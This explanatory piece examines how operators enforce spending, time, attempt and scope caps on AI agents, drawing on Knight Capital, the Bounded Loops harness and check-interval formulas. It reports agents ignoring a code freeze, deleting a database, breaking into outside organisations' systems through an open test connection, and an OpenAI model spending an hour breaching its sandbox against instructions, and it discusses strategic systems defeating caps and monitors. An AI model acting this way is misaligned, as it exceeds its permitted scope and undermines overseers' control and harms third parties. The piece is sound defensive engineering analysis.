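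On 1 August 2012, with this rule in force, the broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of a software error. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes the error. Knight had updated the program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of eight servers, which left an old function in place there. That function had once counted the shares it bought or sold and stopped when an order was complete. In 2005, Knight had moved the counter to another part of the program and never retested the function.

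When the market opened, 212 customer orders reached the eighth server. It had no working counter, so it kept sending new orders for each of them. In about 45 minutes, it made 4 million trades in 154 stocks. This left Knight with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares, and it had also sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own.

A time limit would have had to be extremely short to help. Knight lost an average of about $10 million a minute, so even a five-minute limit would have allowed a loss of roughly $51 million. A one-hour limit would have expired only after the damage was complete.

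A limit on position size could have taken effect almost immediately. The unwanted trades went into an account for which Knight had set a $2 million limit. At the average rate, the positions would have reached that limit in less than a second. If Knight had lost the same proportion of $2 million as it did of the full position, it would have lost about $140,000, plus any losses from orders already sent.

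But Knight hadn't connected the $2 million limit to the software that sent the orders. Its main monitoring tool showed positions only after the trades, lagged when trading was heavy, didn't display the limits, and relied on a person to notice a problem. An internal system had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty, in its first case under the rule.

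Knight's failure came from one program repeating its own mistake, whereas the Beer Game agents amplified one another. It still affected other investors, who bought and sold at distorted prices. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight's trades made up over half of the volume.

The SEC also criticised Knight for not comparing the orders that left the program with those that had entered it. A firm can make that comparison without estimating a safe position or a normal day's trading. A program that receives 212 orders and sends out millions is almost certainly broken, and a simple ratio would have revealed this within moments. A similar check could suit many agents. An operator may not know how many records an agent should change in a day, but can tell that an agent asked to correct one invoice shouldn't change a thousand.

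## What must be true of a cap for it to hold?

Knight Capital had chosen a sensible limit but never connected it to the software that sent its orders. An operator can make the same kind of mistake with an AI agent by stating the limit only in the model's instructions, giving every child agent its own copy of the limit, letting a restart set the counter back to zero, or letting the account refill automatically when the money runs out. In each case, the agent can exceed the apparent cap by accident.

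### Keeping the limit out of the model's hands

Something other than the model has to enforce a cap. A model can ignore an instruction, as the Replit agent did during a code freeze.

AWS's *AGENTSUS01-BP05 Adopt specification-driven tasks for frontier agents and long-running workflows* doesn't clearly distinguish between telling an agent its limits and enforcing them. It recommends that an agent that starts other agents pass on its remaining budget and time, either as parameters in AWS's workflow service or, with another tool, in the child agent's system prompt or the data sent with the task. Software can compare a parameter with actual spending and stop the child when the budget runs out. A figure in a system prompt may help the child plan, but it doesn't enforce the limit.

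The agent also shouldn't be able to edit its own limit. Coding agents often change configuration files, and one whose runs keep ending early might change the setting that ends them, just as it would fix a failing test. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Bounded Loops*, describe a harness they built that guards against this. The developer lists the files the agent may not touch, and the harness ends the run if any of them changes. The harness also keeps its own records outside the agent's folder.

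### Sharing one allowance among child agents

AWS warns that a cost ceiling fails at the first delegation if the parent agent doesn't pass on its remaining budget. Passing it on isn't always enough, because several children can each receive the full remainder. If an agent has spent $40 of its $100 budget and starts three children at once, each with a $60 limit, the children can spend $180 and the whole job can cost $220.

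Giving each of five child agents $20 keeps the total at $100, but one may run out just before it finishes while another leaves $15 unused. A shared account avoids this, but one agent stuck in a loop could then spend all the money. The operator can combine the two by putting $60 in a shared account and limiting each agent to $30.

Time works differently, because it passes for all the children at once. If the parent has twenty minutes left, three children running in parallel can each have the full twenty minutes without making the job finish late. It's safer to give them a deadline than a number of minutes, because a child that waits in a queue would otherwise start its twenty minutes late.

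### Retries, repairs and restarts

Retries can also multiply the number of requests. Suppose the harness tries a failed call up to three times, and the software library that sends it also tries three times. One step can then send nine paid requests, so a limit of 75 steps allows 675. To prevent this, the harness has to count outgoing requests instead of steps.

Bhardwaj and colleagues deal with a harder case, in which a failure late in a job sends the work back to an earlier task. Their harness divides a job into tasks. For each task, an agent makes an attempt and a separate program, called a gate, checks the result. This repeats until the gate accepts the work or the task runs out of attempts, even if the agent claims to have finished sooner.

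Now suppose one task extracts figures from invoices and the next matches them to payments. If the matching fails, the figures may be wrong, so the harness can return to the first task and give both tasks a fresh set of attempts. Bhardwaj and colleagues call this a repair. A job with repairs could go on forever, because each repair restores the attempts that were supposed to run out. They prove that it ends if the whole job has a single allowance of R repairs:

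maximum attempts = (R + 1) × total attempts allowed for all tasks

Four tasks with five attempts each allow 20 attempts in total, or 60 if the operator permits two repairs. The operator can read every number in the formula from a file before the run starts.

The proof works like a countdown timer that shows hours and minutes. Each attempt takes off a minute. A repair can add minutes back, but it always takes off an hour, and nothing adds hours. The timer must therefore reach zero, provided that each attempt ends and the run isn't waiting for a person's approval.

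Bhardwaj and colleagues warn that if each task had its own repair allowance instead, two tasks could send work back to each other forever. This could happen only if a repair also restored the tasks' allowances, but that would be an easy mistake to make in a system where a repair restores nearly everything else.

The count also has to survive a crash. A program that keeps its count in memory loses it on restarting, which may have happened to the Codex user whose session restarted 76 times. The harness in *Bounded Loops* counts repairs from a log on disk. When its developers removed this feature to check whether their tests would detect the change, the test never finished because the run kept repairing itself.

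The formula limits the number of attempts, and a separate proof limits running time. Neither limits spending, although the paper's subtitle includes "spend bounds". An attempt can include many calls to the model, so the operator still needs a maximum cost per attempt. If that is $2, 60 attempts cost at most $120. The harness also accepts a token limit, but the proofs don't cover it.

The harness can also end a task after several attempts in a row that change nothing. Bhardwaj and colleagues tried this with a limit of ten attempts and a rule to stop after three in a row without progress. A worker that made no progress stopped after three attempts, and one that stalled after four good attempts stopped after seven. The worker was a simple script, so the trial shows that the harness counts correctly but not how often real agents stall.

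### Limiting each call

A limit on the number of calls counts listing a folder the same as renting a server for a year. PocketOS lost its database to a single request. The operator therefore also has to limit what one call can do, whether in dollars, records or time, and withhold permission for actions that would be disastrous even once.

Glean's *Agent execution limits* describes both kinds of cap in the company's workplace agents. The harness limits the number of tool calls in a run and the amount of data each call can return. Without the second limit, one very broad search could make every later step more expensive. If the search returned 100,000 tokens and the model reread them in each of 30 later steps, the rereading would total three million tokens and cost $12 at the $4 per million used in the earlier examples.

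A single call can also outlast a time limit. In *Bounded Loops*, the harness stops each attempt when the remaining time runs out. It exempts the gate, because a check that stops halfway gives no verdict. The longest possible run is therefore the time limit plus the longest check. In the released software, a check may take as long as the time limit, so a run with a 15-minute limit could last 30 minutes. That is a reasonable choice, but an operator who has promised a customer 15 minutes needs to know about it.

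### Stopping, and reporting the stop

Some spending limits refill automatically instead of stopping the work. *The token wallet that refilled itself* (Churchill, 2026) retells a Fortune story about Branden Jenkins, chief executive of the billing company Maxio, who gave an agent a prepaid wallet that charged his card another $1,000 whenever it ran out. The agent used about $1,000 of tokens over a weekend. Jenkins thought the agent's efficiency was worth an occasional surprise of that size, but the wallet would have kept charging his card even if the agent had used $10,000.

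A cap can hold with automatic refills if the operator also limits the number of refills. With at most two refills a month, a full $1,000 wallet can lose no more than $3,000 in that month. With no limit on refills, the $1,000 determines only how often the card is charged. Albergotti's account had the same problem with much smaller refills.

When a cap stops a run, the system has to report that the run stopped. Glean ends scheduled runs after about 30 minutes, and its documentation warns that this happens "without a clear application error". Suppose such an agent updates 400 customer records each night and gets through 250 before time runs out. Unless something marks the run as incomplete, the next program or person may treat all 400 as up to date, in which case the cap has prevented a long run but caused a new accidental failure.

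When a cap cuts off data, the agent needs to know how much is missing. When Glean shortens a search result to fit its size limit, some tools also return the total number of matches, so the agent can tell the user that it read 500 of 2,000 records. Without that total, the agent could easily describe the 500 records as the full set.

The reason a task stopped also matters. Bhardwaj and colleagues distinguish a task that ran out of attempts from one where the checking software broke, because more attempts might help the first but not the second. This distinction wasn't enough in one of their experiments, where a task was correctly recorded as out of attempts on every run, but no record showed the real cause, which was that the agent program was returning nothing.

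They also reserve part of the time limit for a final turn in which the agent can write down what it has done. A 15-minute limit with a one-minute reserve, for example, leaves 14 minutes for work. The notes can carry over the agent's mistakes, but with them the next run doesn't have to start from nothing.

### Limits that nobody enforced

*Bounded Loops* describes a time limit that failed in the authors' own software. The software included 69 ready-made tasks, each with a time limit. It checked that the limit was a valid number, displayed it before the run and recorded it afterwards. But it compared the limit with the clock only before each attempt, so one task with a limit of 120 seconds ran a single attempt for more than 300 seconds. An unrelated default in another part of the program finally stopped it.

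The same gap in Docker's agent software lasts only as long as one model call or tool call, but in *Bounded Loops* it lasted a whole attempt, and an agent might do most of the job in one attempt.

Once the time limits were enforced, most of them turned out to be too short. Of the 69 tasks, 65 allowed 60 seconds for up to ten attempts, or six seconds each. Nobody had noticed because the demonstration worker took about 0.4 seconds per attempt. When Bhardwaj and colleagues timed 31 turns by real agents, the median was 48.3 seconds and the longest was 270.6. More than half of those turns would have fitted into 60 seconds, so they overstate the problem when they write that none of the old limits could have accommodated a single real turn. Still, very few runs would have had time for a second attempt.

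To catch such cases, the researchers ask of every limit, "what test fails if I delete the enforcement?" A developer deletes the code that enforces the limit from a copy of the program and runs the usual tests. If they all pass, none of them checks the limit, and it could be missing from the real program without anyone noticing. The researchers tried this after repairing the time limit, using a run limited to two seconds. With the repair removed, the run lasted 60.1 seconds and the test failed, as it should.

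A cap holds only if something enforces it, and reading the configuration can't show whether anything does. One team reports finding six limits in its own work that somebody had declared but nothing enforced. The team had also proved mathematically that nobody could secretly alter the harness's log, but the proof depended on a chain of digital fingerprints that the software wasn't writing, and this went unnoticed through four releases.

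Most operators can't delete code from a commercial harness, but they can set a very low limit and give the agent a job that is bound to exceed it. The tests below apply this idea to the different ways a cap can fail.

| Test | Sign that the cap doesn't hold |
|---|---|
| Give a $5 job a budget of $1 | Spending continues well past $1 |
| Have the agent share that job among three children | Each child spends up to $1 |
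| Stop the harness halfway and restart it | The counter begins again at zero |
| Let the prepaid credit run out | The account buys more |
| Under a one-minute limit, call a tool that waits ten minutes | The run lasts ten minutes |
| Look up any of these runs in the log afterwards | The log lists it as finished |

A test can also confirm a mistake in the code. The time reserved for the agent's final notes was supposed to be less than half the time limit, but the code allowed exactly half. The test for a 60-second limit passed because its author had taken the expected value, 30 seconds, from the code. A reviewer found the mistake by checking the code against the original rule for a range of limits.

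### A test network with an open connection

Scope caps can be missing too, and the consequences can be worse. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) describes tests in which Claude models had to find hidden information on a simulated computer network. Anthropic told the models in the prompt that they had no internet access. But because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the testing company that provided the environment, the machines were connected to the internet, and neither company knew. The models broke into the real systems of three organisations.

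The prompt told the models they were offline, but their environments were not isolated. That statement may have made matters worse, since a model told it is offline has some reason to treat whatever it finds as part of the exercise. In September, Anthropic blamed the models' own reasoning more than it had in July, but it still believed the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

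People had also relied on the missing barrier. Anthropic ran these tests without the safeguards it applies to released models, because it wanted to measure what the models could do. Anthropic acknowledges that this is safe only if the environment is properly contained. A cap that people wrongly trust can therefore be more dangerous than no cap, because they may drop other precautions.

The open connection went unnoticed for months. Anthropic found the first three incidents in July by reviewing 141,006 test runs, after OpenAI had disclosed its own incident. That review missed some runs that also had internet access, and in August Anthropic found a fourth incident, which dated from January. The runs involved lasted about 10 to 34 hours. A shorter time limit might have ended some of them before they did harm, but the connection was open from the start.

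Anthropic writes that carefully checking every route to the internet before the tests began would have helped to reveal the problem. In the simplest version, a program on the test machine tries to reach an outside address, and the run doesn't start if the program succeeds. The program has to try more than one route, because a machine that can't open a website may still be able to download software packages.

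Meta had a similar problem. According to ComplexDiscovery, the company confirmed that a misconfiguration by its evaluator had given its Muse Spark 1.1 model internet access. A test by the UK AI Security Institute was different because the institute had deliberately given the model it tested internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), so no barrier was missing.

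### How many companies have these controls?

The most direct figures come from Cognizant (2026), a technology services company that surveyed 250 managers responsible for technology spending. They worked in the US, the UK and India, at companies with annual revenue of at least $500 million, and answered between 27 August and 5 September 2026. Some 97% of their organisations had seen an agent session exceed its expected cost or activity, and 36% had seen one that materially affected budgets or operations. The least common safeguard in the survey was loop and retry breakers, which automatically stop an agent that keeps repeating itself. Only 32% had them.

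Cognizant has a commercial interest in these results, because it sells a product for controlling AI costs and advertises it on the same page. The 97% is also less alarming than it sounds, because a session that cost $6 instead of an expected $5 would presumably count, and large companies run many sessions. If each session had a 0.5% chance of exceeding expectations, a company that ran 1,000 sessions would have a 99.3% chance of having at least one that did. The 36% is a better indicator of serious trouble, although each respondent decided what counted as material.

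Companies outside the 32% may still have had caps, since a company can have a firm budget without a loop breaker. The 32% could also be too high, because the managers reported which controls their organisations had. Anyone reading the configuration of the 69 tasks in *Bounded Loops* would likewise have reported 69 time limits, whether or not those limits worked.

Independent figures are scarce. Bhardwaj and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by Wei in which 42 of 70 open-source agent projects used some version of the basic unstructured loop. That count doesn't show how many projects had caps, because a basic loop can still have a step limit.

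They also looked at two harnesses from large developers, though they aren't neutral because they make a competing one. Microsoft's harness limits the number of steps in a request, but they found no documented limit that would stop a run midway for using too many tokens or too much time. DeepSeek's harness, published in August 2026, limits the number of rounds. Its documentation lists token, price and time budgets as features left for later.

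## How tight should a cap be, and what does it cost?

Once a cap is properly enforced, the operator has to choose how long it should be. A very short limit keeps interrupting good work, while a very long one lets an agent build on a mistake for hours. If something checks the work at the end of each run, a simple formula gives a good starting value.

### The best interval between checks

Suppose an agent makes a mistake with probability e at each step, and a check costs as much as c steps of work. If the check finds a mistake, the agent returns to the last accepted point and repeats the whole run. Each attempt at a run of k steps costs k + c and succeeds with probability (1 − e)^k, so the agent needs 1/(1 − e)^k attempts on average. Dividing the total by k gives:

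cost per completed step = (1 + c/k) / (1 − e)^k

Longer runs spread the cost of a check over more steps, but they also mean more repeated work. When e is small, the cost is roughly 1 + c/k + ek, plus a small amount that doesn't depend on k. The sum of c/k and ek is smallest when the two are equal, which gives:

best k ≈ √(c/e)

With a 1% error rate and a check that costs four steps, the rule gives 20 steps. The exact optimum is about 18.

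| Steps between checks | Cost per completed step |
|---|---|
| 5 | 1.89 |
| 10 | 1.55 |
| 18 | 1.46 |
| 30 | 1.53 |
| 69 | 2.12 |
| 100 | 2.84 |

Halving or doubling the best interval adds only 8% or 9% to the cost, so rough estimates of e and c are good enough.

*Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) derives this formula for AI agents and connects it to the Young–Daly rule, which supercomputer operators use to decide how often to save a long computation. The standard form of that rule gives a longer interval, 28 steps in this example, because a crash is noticed at once and wastes only half an interval on average. An agent's mistake goes unnoticed until the next check, so it wastes the whole interval.

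The researchers tested the formula on GPT-6 Astra, a recent OpenAI model, using chains of 16 arithmetic steps. The model got about 4.9% of the steps wrong. When each check was counted as 1, 4 or 16 steps of work, the formula predicted that checking every 4, 8 or 16 steps, respectively, would take the least total work of the intervals tested, and the measurements agreed. In a further test on 100 new chains, a rule fixed in advance set the interval at four steps. One chain failed, and the average number of model calls matched the forecast of 25.2. However, the check was a small program that could calculate the right answer, and few operators have such a check.

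### Where the formula goes wrong

Real checks let some bad runs through, and changing the interval can't fully make up for that. Adding a second, independent check can help. Suppose a 20-step run has an 18% chance of containing a mistake, and each check accepts 10% of bad runs and rejects 5% of good ones. Work that passes one check has a 2.3% chance of being wrong, and work that passes two independent checks has about a 0.25% chance. Asking the same model twice probably helps much less, because it may miss the same mistake both times.

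Checking a long run also usually takes longer than checking a short one. If checking time is exactly proportional to the length of the run, longer runs save no checking time, and the best interval is a single step, as Zhao and colleagues point out. Waiting longer between checks is justified only if part of each check takes a fixed amount of time, such as the time a reviewer needs to remember what the job was about.

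If the agent needs another 20 steps to reread its files after each failed run, the work per completed step at an 18-step interval rises from 1.46 to 1.68 steps. The best interval only falls from 18 steps to 17. It's much worse if the old mistake remains after a restart, because the agent can then repeat the run forever without passing the check.

The error rate can also vary, and in the arithmetic test it differed sharply between points in a chain. If it always stays between 0.5% and 2%, the cost at an 18-step interval stays between 1.34 and 1.76. But some runs may contain a step that the agent gets wrong every time, so the operator also needs a limit on the number of attempts.

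### Checking before a dangerous action

The formula assumes that the agent can fix any mistake by redoing the work. But if an agent deletes a database and its backups on step 3, a check at step 18 can detect the loss but not undo it. An action that could do severe or irreversible damage needs a check beforehand, however often checks usually happen.

That check is worth paying for if it prevents more expected damage than it costs. If an action has a 0.1% chance of being a mistake that costs $10,000, the expected loss is $10, so a $2 check is worthwhile if it catches more than a fifth of such mistakes.

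*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends deciding which actions need a person's approval based on how much damage they could do and whether they could be undone. An operator can shorten the list of dangerous actions by making more of them reversible. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) describes an open-source coding agent that saves a snapshot of the project's files at every step that changes them. The operator then loses little more than the time it takes to undo a mistaken edit, though a snapshot can't recall an email or reverse a payment.

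### When should a person check?

Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, built a similar model of how long a task takes the person supervising it. They first watched eight people supervise real agents. When the result was wrong, people usually went through the steps from the start to find the first mistake, told the agent how to fix it, and waited while it redid the work from that point. The model assigns a time to each of these activities and a success rate to each step. It then works backwards from the end of the task to find the checks that minimise the expected total time.

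In the main study, 48 people supervised a simulated agent on shopping, image-editing and cooking-game tasks of 8 to 16 steps. The timing of checks came from a model based on the assumption that the agent got between 87.5% and 93% of steps right, depending on the task. With these checks, tasks took an average of 228.9 seconds, 13.5% less than the 264.7 seconds they took with a single check at the end. Each check also took 38% less time on average, since people had fewer steps to consider. The extra checks were preferred by 39 participants.

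Extra checks cut the time taken by about 29% when the mistake came early and by 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late. This is encouraging because real agents seem to make their serious mistakes early.

The 13.5% figure probably overstates the average saving, because every run in the comparison contained a mistake. At the assumed success rates, about a third of runs would have no mistakes, and extra checks would only slow those down. The average saving would then fall from 36 seconds to at most 24.

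In a simulated 16-step task, Zhou and colleagues varied the success rate per step. At 70% or below, the model placed a check after nearly every step. The number of checks fell quickly above 80%, and at 99% only the final check remained. With the times they used, a halfway check at 99% would take 10 seconds and save about 8 on average. At 70%, it may be better not to use the agent at all. One of the eight people in the first study would rather have done the job themselves than check every step.

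### Approval by habit

People also check less carefully when they have to approve many requests, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask by default before running a command or changing a file. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most of the commands are probably safe. Anthropic's test of dangerous commands is more worrying, because people caught only 143 of 1,053, or 13.6%, according to Hyrax, a website that summarised the test. They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. These are Anthropic's own figures, reported second-hand, and the company was using them to justify making the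 classifier the default.

The $2 check in the earlier example would prevent only $1.36 of expected damage at a 13.6% catch rate, and 50 cents at 5%. Fewer requests might keep people more alert, but they missed most of the dangerous commands even early in a session.

Hyrax also reports that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes. Users may read a plan more carefully than a single command, or they may disagree with plans more often. If they do read plans more carefully, one check of the plan could be worth more than dozens of requests to approve commands, especially since mistakes in the plan affect everything that follows.

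Reviewers of finished code may develop the same habit. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) studied people who had reviewed code from at least two agents. Their approval rates for Codex, Copilot and Devin rose over time by 8.7 to 9.8 percentage points. Their approval rate for a fourth agent fell, but there was very little data for it. The paper suggests that the similar rises reflect a change in the reviewers rather than in any one agent. That is plausible, but all three agents could have improved over the same period.

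In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners said they had stopped reviewing permission requests because of time pressure, fatigue or too much information. Repeated approval is therefore poor evidence that a user trusts the agent, and an operator shouldn't treat it as a reason to loosen a cap.

The requests can also be hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the request showed a command without making clear what it would do to the files. For example, a request to run a program called `setup.py` looks routine, but the program could do almost anything.

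People who turn off approval requests may still supervise the agent. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data in which experienced Claude Code users approved actions automatically more often but also interrupted the agent more often. They may have been watching the work instead of answering every request.

### What an interruption can break

Stopping an agent partway through a job can cause new failures. Suppose an agent has to change a customer's address in three databases and reaches its limit after the second. The records don't match, and on its next run the agent has to work out which are correct.

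*Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (2026) studied what agents do after a block of work fails. Some agents repeated changes they had already made, while others made new, incorrect changes or deleted things. A search for duplicates would therefore miss some of the damage. One older remedy is to hold back a block's changes until the whole block succeeds, so that an interrupted block changes nothing. The paper recommends research on this kind of remedy but doesn't test it.

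Payments are particularly risky to interrupt. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) describes a draft protocol that records a charge before it returns a response. If the response gets lost, a retry without a stable label can record the charge again. A cap could cause the same problem by ending the run before the agent saves the response. The harness should create and keep the label, because *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* found that labels supplied by the model were unreliable.

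Even a correct label may not work after a long delay. *The Defect Is in the Arithmetic Between the Files* (2026) explains that payment servers keep these labels for only a limited time. Suppose a server deletes them after 24 hours. If a cap stops an agent on Friday evening and nobody reviews the work until Monday, a retry could pay the same invoice a second time. The operator should look up the original payment before letting the agent continue.

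The next run may also start with less information than the last one had. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026), GPT models' summaries left out, on average, more than one of three categories of forbidden behaviour, and did so from the first compaction on. Handover notes could well have similar gaps. Bui warns that repeatedly summarising a summary adds distortion, and recommends periodically writing a new summary from the full history.

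### Useful work lost to tight limits

Frequent human checks prevent an agent from working while its user is away. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* quotes a customer who started an agent at 10 p.m. The agent worked until 5 a.m. and produced three proposed code changes. A one-hour cap with human review would have stopped it at 11 p.m. and left the other six hours of work for the next day.

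The seller chose this testimonial, and nobody knows how typical it is. Anthropic also reports that business customers who use auto mode submit about 25% more code changes. But productive developers may be more likely to choose auto mode, and the number of changes doesn't measure their value.

Rules that stop an agent for repeating itself can also be too strict. *CANDID* (2026) tested a loop detector on an agent that operates desktop software. When the detector intervened after only two repeats, the agent succeeded on 33.04% of tasks, compared with 32.82% without the system. More tolerant settings did better. Some jobs require the same action several times, such as clicking "next" through a long form.

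For *The Perils of Agency* (2026), Lee, He and colleagues interviewed 35 IBM developers who build agents. Twelve described trade-offs between safeguards and an agent's performance, including reduced value, flexibility or accuracy. Twenty-two mentioned the engineering work safeguards require, which continues after release because someone has to maintain them. Only three described using timeouts. The interviews covered one company, and a developer who didn't mention a safeguard may still have used it, so these counts don't establish how common each problem is. The interviews suggest that developers may leave out a cap because it makes the product worse or takes too long to build.

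### Finding the number by experiment

Published limits vary widely. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 20 to 50 steps as typical. *Don't Regenerate, Debug* (2026) describes an agent that repairs programs for specialised AI chips, with limits of 240 turns per session and 600 per task. Its harness can stop it much earlier if the repairs aren't making progress. A 50-step limit would probably be far too low for that agent, while a 600-step limit would be far too high for one that answers simple customer questions.

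Bui doubts that operators can calculate the best thresholds, because these depend on how the model, the users and the surrounding software interact. He recommends starting with conservative values and adjusting them after seeing which runs end too early and which loop for too long. This advice comes from building one agent, without a controlled comparison, but it seems sensible. Operators can use the square-root rule to set the first value and then correct it with real data.

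The most useful data for setting a cap are the lengths of successful and failed runs. *Resource Constraints and Performance in Agentic AI Systems* (Salman, Halgamuge and Susnjak, 2026) plots how many of 23 tasks two agents completed within different time limits. OpenClaw eventually completed six. A limit of either 30 or 60 seconds would have kept five of those successes. At least a quarter of OpenClaw's runs lasted more than 70 seconds, so the 60-second limit would have cut off many failing runs and only one successful one. The sample is tiny, with one attempt per task, and both agents used GPT-4o mini, an old and fairly weak model. The method is still good, and an operator could repeat it with a few hundred real jobs.

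To decide whether to extend a limit, the operator can compare the cost of the extra steps with the value of the extra successes. Suppose ten out of a hundred runs reach a 50-step limit, and another 25 steps would cost $5 per run. If the $50 extension lets two more runs succeed, and each success is worth $40, the operator gains $30. Another 25 steps after that might add no successes.

To learn how tight a cap should be, an operator has to let some test runs continue past the limit, preferably on a copy of the system where mistakes do no harm. Runs that the cap stopped aren't enough, because nobody knows how they would have ended.

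### Revising the cap for a new model

Suppose a new model reduces the error rate from 1% to 0.1%, and a check still takes as much work as four steps. The best interval between checks rises from 18 steps to about 61. Keeping the 18-step interval raises the work per completed step from 1.13 steps to 1.24, which is tolerable. But the reviewer also has to check more than three times as often and finds far fewer mistakes per check, which is likely to encourage approval by habit.

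Leaving a cap too loose can add more to the cost per completed step. If the operator moves the original agent to unfamiliar software and its error rate rises to 5%, the best interval falls to seven steps, with a cost of 2.25 per completed step. Keeping the old 18-step interval would raise that cost to 3.08.

Better models don't always call for longer runs, because checks can improve too. If the error rate and the resources needed for each check both fall to a tenth, the square-root rule still gives 20 steps, so the operator has to measure both.

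A limit can also become looser without anyone changing it. A model that works twice as fast can take twice as many actions in an hour, and it may also do more in each step. In another experiment by Zhao and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra answered chains of 16 linked maths problems, each chain in a single call. It got the final answer right for 65 of 70 chains, compared with all 70 when it worked step by step with checks. A limit of 16 calls would therefore allow 16 chains if the model answers each one in a single call, but at most one if it works step by step.

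Operators may not have time to keep a cap up to date. Nine of the developers Lee and colleagues interviewed had postponed safeguards under time pressure, especially when models or products changed faster than their teams could evaluate new protections. A fixed set of test jobs makes updating the cap manageable. The operator can run it whenever the model, tools or type of work changes, and compare the error rate, the cost of a check and the lengths of successful runs with earlier results.

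Greater reliability is a weaker reason to loosen a scope cap. If a model makes a tenth as many destructive mistakes and the operator lets each one do ten times as much damage, the expected loss stays the same. But the worst single failure becomes ten times as large, and a company that could survive losing $10,000 may not survive losing $100,000.

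## What is a cap worth when the system works against it?

Accidental errors happen at arbitrary times, so less running time and narrower access usually reduce the damage they do. A strategic system, one that acts to get past its limits, can choose when to act and what to target. It may respond to a shorter running time by acting sooner, and to narrower access by going after the most valuable target it can still reach.

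Suppose an agent can take a hundred actions, one of which would cost $10,000 and the others $10 each. An agent that takes one at random by mistake costs about $110 on average. A system that intends damage costs $10,000, because it picks the worst action. If the operator limits the damage from any single action to $1,000, the average accident costs about $20. But a system that intends damage can take the worst action ten times, at $1,000 each, and still do $10,000 of damage. If each run allows only one such action, it can use ten permitted runs.

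A cap can make a harmful action less likely or make it impossible. Making it less likely is worth little against a system that chooses when to act, because a two-hour timer still leaves that system two hours to do harm. Caps that make an action impossible work against both accidents and deliberate attempts, as long as the system can't get around them. An agent with no route to the internet can't send a file out, and a $1,000 limit on the total for all runs prevents the system from spending more by spreading it across runs.

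### Adding safeguards together

Operators can combine a cap with other safeguards, so that one catches what another misses. Engineers call this defence in depth. Suppose three safeguards each miss 10% of harmful actions. If their failures are independent, only 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, of harmful actions get past all three. If the same actions defeat all three, 10% still get past, the same as with one safeguard.

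Most real combinations probably fall somewhere between. Suppose a share c of harmful actions defeats all three safeguards for a common reason, and the safeguards fail independently on the rest. If each one still misses 10% overall, then:

share that gets past all three = c + (1 − c) × ((0.1 − c)/(1 − c))³

| Actions that defeat all three for a common reason | Actions that get past all three |
|---|---|
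| None | 0.1% |
| 1% | 1.07% |
| 2% | 2.05% |
| 5% | 5.01% |
| 10% | 10% |

If the safeguards share a weakness that lets through only 2% of harmful actions, the combination is about twenty times worse than it would be if they failed independently. Adding a fourth safeguard with the same weakness barely helps, because 2.00% still gets through. Adding instead a poor safeguard that misses half of all harmful actions, but for unrelated reasons, would cut the share that gets through to 1.03%. This is a good argument for keeping a crude cap alongside a sophisticated monitor, because the cap may catch far less than a second monitor would but is more likely to catch what the first one misses.

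These figures apply to a single harmful action, and a system that can keep trying is more likely to succeed. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of 1,000 independent attempts does is 63%. If the operator shuts the system down the first time any safeguard catches it, the chance stays at about 0.1%, because the system almost always loses its access on the first try. Blocking an action but letting the system continue is therefore a much weaker safeguard than ending the run, although ending runs also loses good work when the alarm is false.

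### Safeguards that fail together

If the same harness counts the seconds for a timer and the dollars for a budget, one fault can disable both. Caps also share other causes of failure with the safeguards around them.

| What goes wrong | What can fail together | What may still hold |
|---|---|---|
| The agent gains control of the machine that runs the harness | Timer, step limit, budget, local log | An account limit set by the model's provider, backups under another login |
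| The agent finds a key with wider access | Permissions, and any budget or approval tied to the original login | A hard limit on the key itself |
| The agent changes its own records | Monitors and people who rely on those records | Records that another company keeps |
| A model reviewing the work has the agent's blind spots | The agent's judgment and the review | Permissions, tests by ordinary software |
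| People wrongly believe the agent is isolated | The isolation, and any precautions they dropped because of it | Defences on the outside systems |

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) recommends independent controls at different layers of an agent system, so that each covers the ways the others fail. Its minimal set includes safety training, isolated environments for tools, full logs and mandatory human review of irreversible actions, but no limit on running time or spending. The survey also sorts the defences it covers into 28 combinations of layer and timing, seven of which have no defence.

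Human review complements a cap because it fails for different reasons than software does. But reviewers do worse as the volume of work rises, according to the survey, and a cap can help by limiting that volume. If an agent may make only twenty changes a day, a reviewer can check each one properly, and the agent can't hide a bad change among thousands of routine ones.

### An hour spent on one barrier

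A safeguard can also weaken because a new model tries harder to get around it. In July 2026, OpenAI described a model that it had trained to work for very long periods and was using internally on a limited scale. In one evaluation, the model found a faster way to train a small language model. It had been told to post the result only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but the benchmark's instructions asked participants to submit results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model followed the benchmark's instructions, and spent about an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment that was supposed to block outside access. Earlier models had given up when they met the same restriction.

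The barrier had always been imperfect, but earlier models had never revealed this. An operator who had tested the sandbox only on them would have thought it was secure. The leak was also hard to reverse. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen the method and used it in their own entries.

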